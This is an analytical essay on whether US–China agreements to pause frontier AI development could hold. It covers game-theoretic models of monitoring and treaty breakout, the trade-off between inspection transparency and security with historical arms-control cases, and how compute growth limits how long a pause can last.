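The game also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits the full 36 months, but the leader then restarts and reaches the final milestone first. The follower's temporary lead is decisive only if the follower can use it while it lasts, for example in a military confrontation.

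Adequate monitoring doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each country expects the other to cheat, both will still race, as in the assurance game between companies.

Even with the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence, a breakout has a 68 per cent chance of succeeding. That monitoring deters a government with the payoffs in the table, but it offers little protection against one that is reckless or wants control more than Gan assumes. Catching 90 per cent of breakouts within 12 months would require a detection rate of ln(10)/12, or 0.19 a month. Monitoring at that rate would reduce each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from pausing.

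Harsher punishments could deter cheating with less monitoring, but governments might not carry them out. Forethought, for example, doubts that China would carry out Plan A's threat to destroy data centres if America cheated. China would lose its own data centres too, leaving each country mainly with the chips it had stored, and China's compute would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth. Restarting development is a more credible threat because it benefits the country that was cheated, but it also brings back the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

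### When inspections threaten security

Gan's cost of monitoring covers resources such as money and staff. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), these costs are usually negligible compared with the cost of arms or war. If the same is true for AI, countries could afford far more monitoring than in Gan's example, and an agreement would last much longer before growing compute ended it.

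Coe and Vaynman think the main obstacle to an agreement is what else inspectors might learn. An agreement needs enough openness to reveal cheating, but not so much that one country would rather use the information to attack or build more weapons. If detecting cheating requires more openness than that, no agreement is possible, even if both countries would benefit from one. They call this the transparency–security trade-off and find it in arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

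Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspections. Inspectors wanted to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that had hidden the programmes, but that office also guarded him. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was still hiding something.

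Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Spies could easily see a battleship under construction, whereas checking aircraft factories would have required inspectors. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would reveal how few military supplies it had.

The United States and the Soviet Union got round this problem when they negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. It later proposed more limited inspections, with a sensor at a factory's exit that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

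AI data centres are more like aircraft factories than battleships, because satellites cannot show what their chips are doing. Inspectors who went inside might learn about model weights, new algorithms or military work. An agreement would therefore benefit from tools like the missile sensor that could confirm the chips were doing permitted work without revealing anything else. Commercial data centres would probably be easier to inspect than military ones, because they contain fewer unrelated secrets.

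Because of such leaks, more monitoring could make the agreement less stable, a possibility that Gan's game leaves out. If inspectors learned enough to help their own country win a race, that country would gain less from continuing to pause. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral organisation could carry out inspections and report only whether a country complied. Each government would have to trust that the other had not infiltrated it, and Iraq's experience would make that difficult.

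### What rivals should know about each other

More information can also make a race more dangerous. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager extend the model by Armstrong and colleagues in which teams give up precautions to win. In their version, luck also matters, so the team with the best performance doesn't always win. They call a race more decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

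Learning how far ahead or behind a rival is can make a race safer or more dangerous. Countries that discover they are far apart compete less, because taking extra risks is unlikely to change who wins, while countries that discover they are close give up more precautions. The first effect is stronger in less decisive races, which makes openness safer than secrecy, but the second is stronger in very decisive ones, where secrecy is safer.

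In the main example, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6. A lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning at that level and an 88 per cent chance at a decisiveness of 20.

This is compatible with Gan's finding that monitoring supports a pause, because Emery-Xu and colleagues study races without an agreement. But if a pause collapsed late, the resulting race might be very decisive, because both countries would have a lot of compute and a clearer idea of how to build the next models. If the countries were nearly equal, this would be another reason for inspectors to report compliance without revealing capabilities. Plan A would instead reveal capabilities by publishing research.

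Openness can help when a country wrongly believes it is behind. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By the time American officials discovered the mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

### A five-year pause and limits on chips

Plan A would hold AI at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. Gan's model assumes that compute quadruples each year, and at that rate neither the main example nor any of the variations above supports an agreement that long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* projects roughly the same growth in compute at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026.

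Compute may grow much more slowly by the 2030s. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's AI computing capacity, measured by electricity use, will grow only 1.25-fold a year by 2031, though more efficient chips would make computing power grow faster. Plan A limits the growth of compute production to fourfold a year, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*. That limit alone would not slow the growth that Gan assumes, but the plan's supplement, as quoted by Forethought, projects that the total stock of compute will grow only about 1.26-fold to twofold a year from 2034 to 2040.

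Since Plan A also lets China catch up, Gan's formula for equal countries is the more relevant one. Suppose a country needs a 12-month lead for a breakout to be decisive. The last month in which both would keep pausing is then

(1/γ) × ln[(e^(12γ) − 1)/(e^(6.89γ) − 1)],

where γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, which is half that of compute. Applying this formula to slower growth gives the results below. If monitoring costs half as much, 3.45 replaces 6.89.

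| Growth of compute each year | Last month at Gan's monitoring cost | Last month at half that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 12 | 26 |
| 2-fold | 22 | 48 |
| 1.6-fold | 31 | 68 |
| 1.26-fold | 60 | 134 |
| None | No limit | No limit |

At Gan's monitoring cost, a five-year pause is possible only if compute grows at the slowest rate Plan A expects. At half that cost, it is possible if compute grows 1.6-fold a year. Slower chip production and cheaper monitoring can therefore partly substitute for each other, although these figures depend on Gan's assumed payoffs.

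Stopping chip growth completely would keep the window from shrinking only if better algorithms did not add to research capacity. Forethought warns that under Plan A, companies could publish methods that the member countries then banned, and a cheating country could use all of them at once. The research ban in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would come closer to stopping the growth in research capacity, though it would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips.

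Limiting chips also means giving up useful things people could do with them. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have made armies easier to monitor by banning all mechanised vehicles, but this would have ended civilian uses too. Governments would face a similar choice about chips, though a limit on new chips would let people keep using existing ones.

If compute keeps growing, Forethought worries that a secret project could reach superintelligence within a week. With a one-week window, deterrence in Gan's game would require about 1.7 findings a month, roughly 30 times as many as the two countries would be willing to pay for. They would also have to restart development within days of a finding, but a government might need those days to decide whether the evidence was real.
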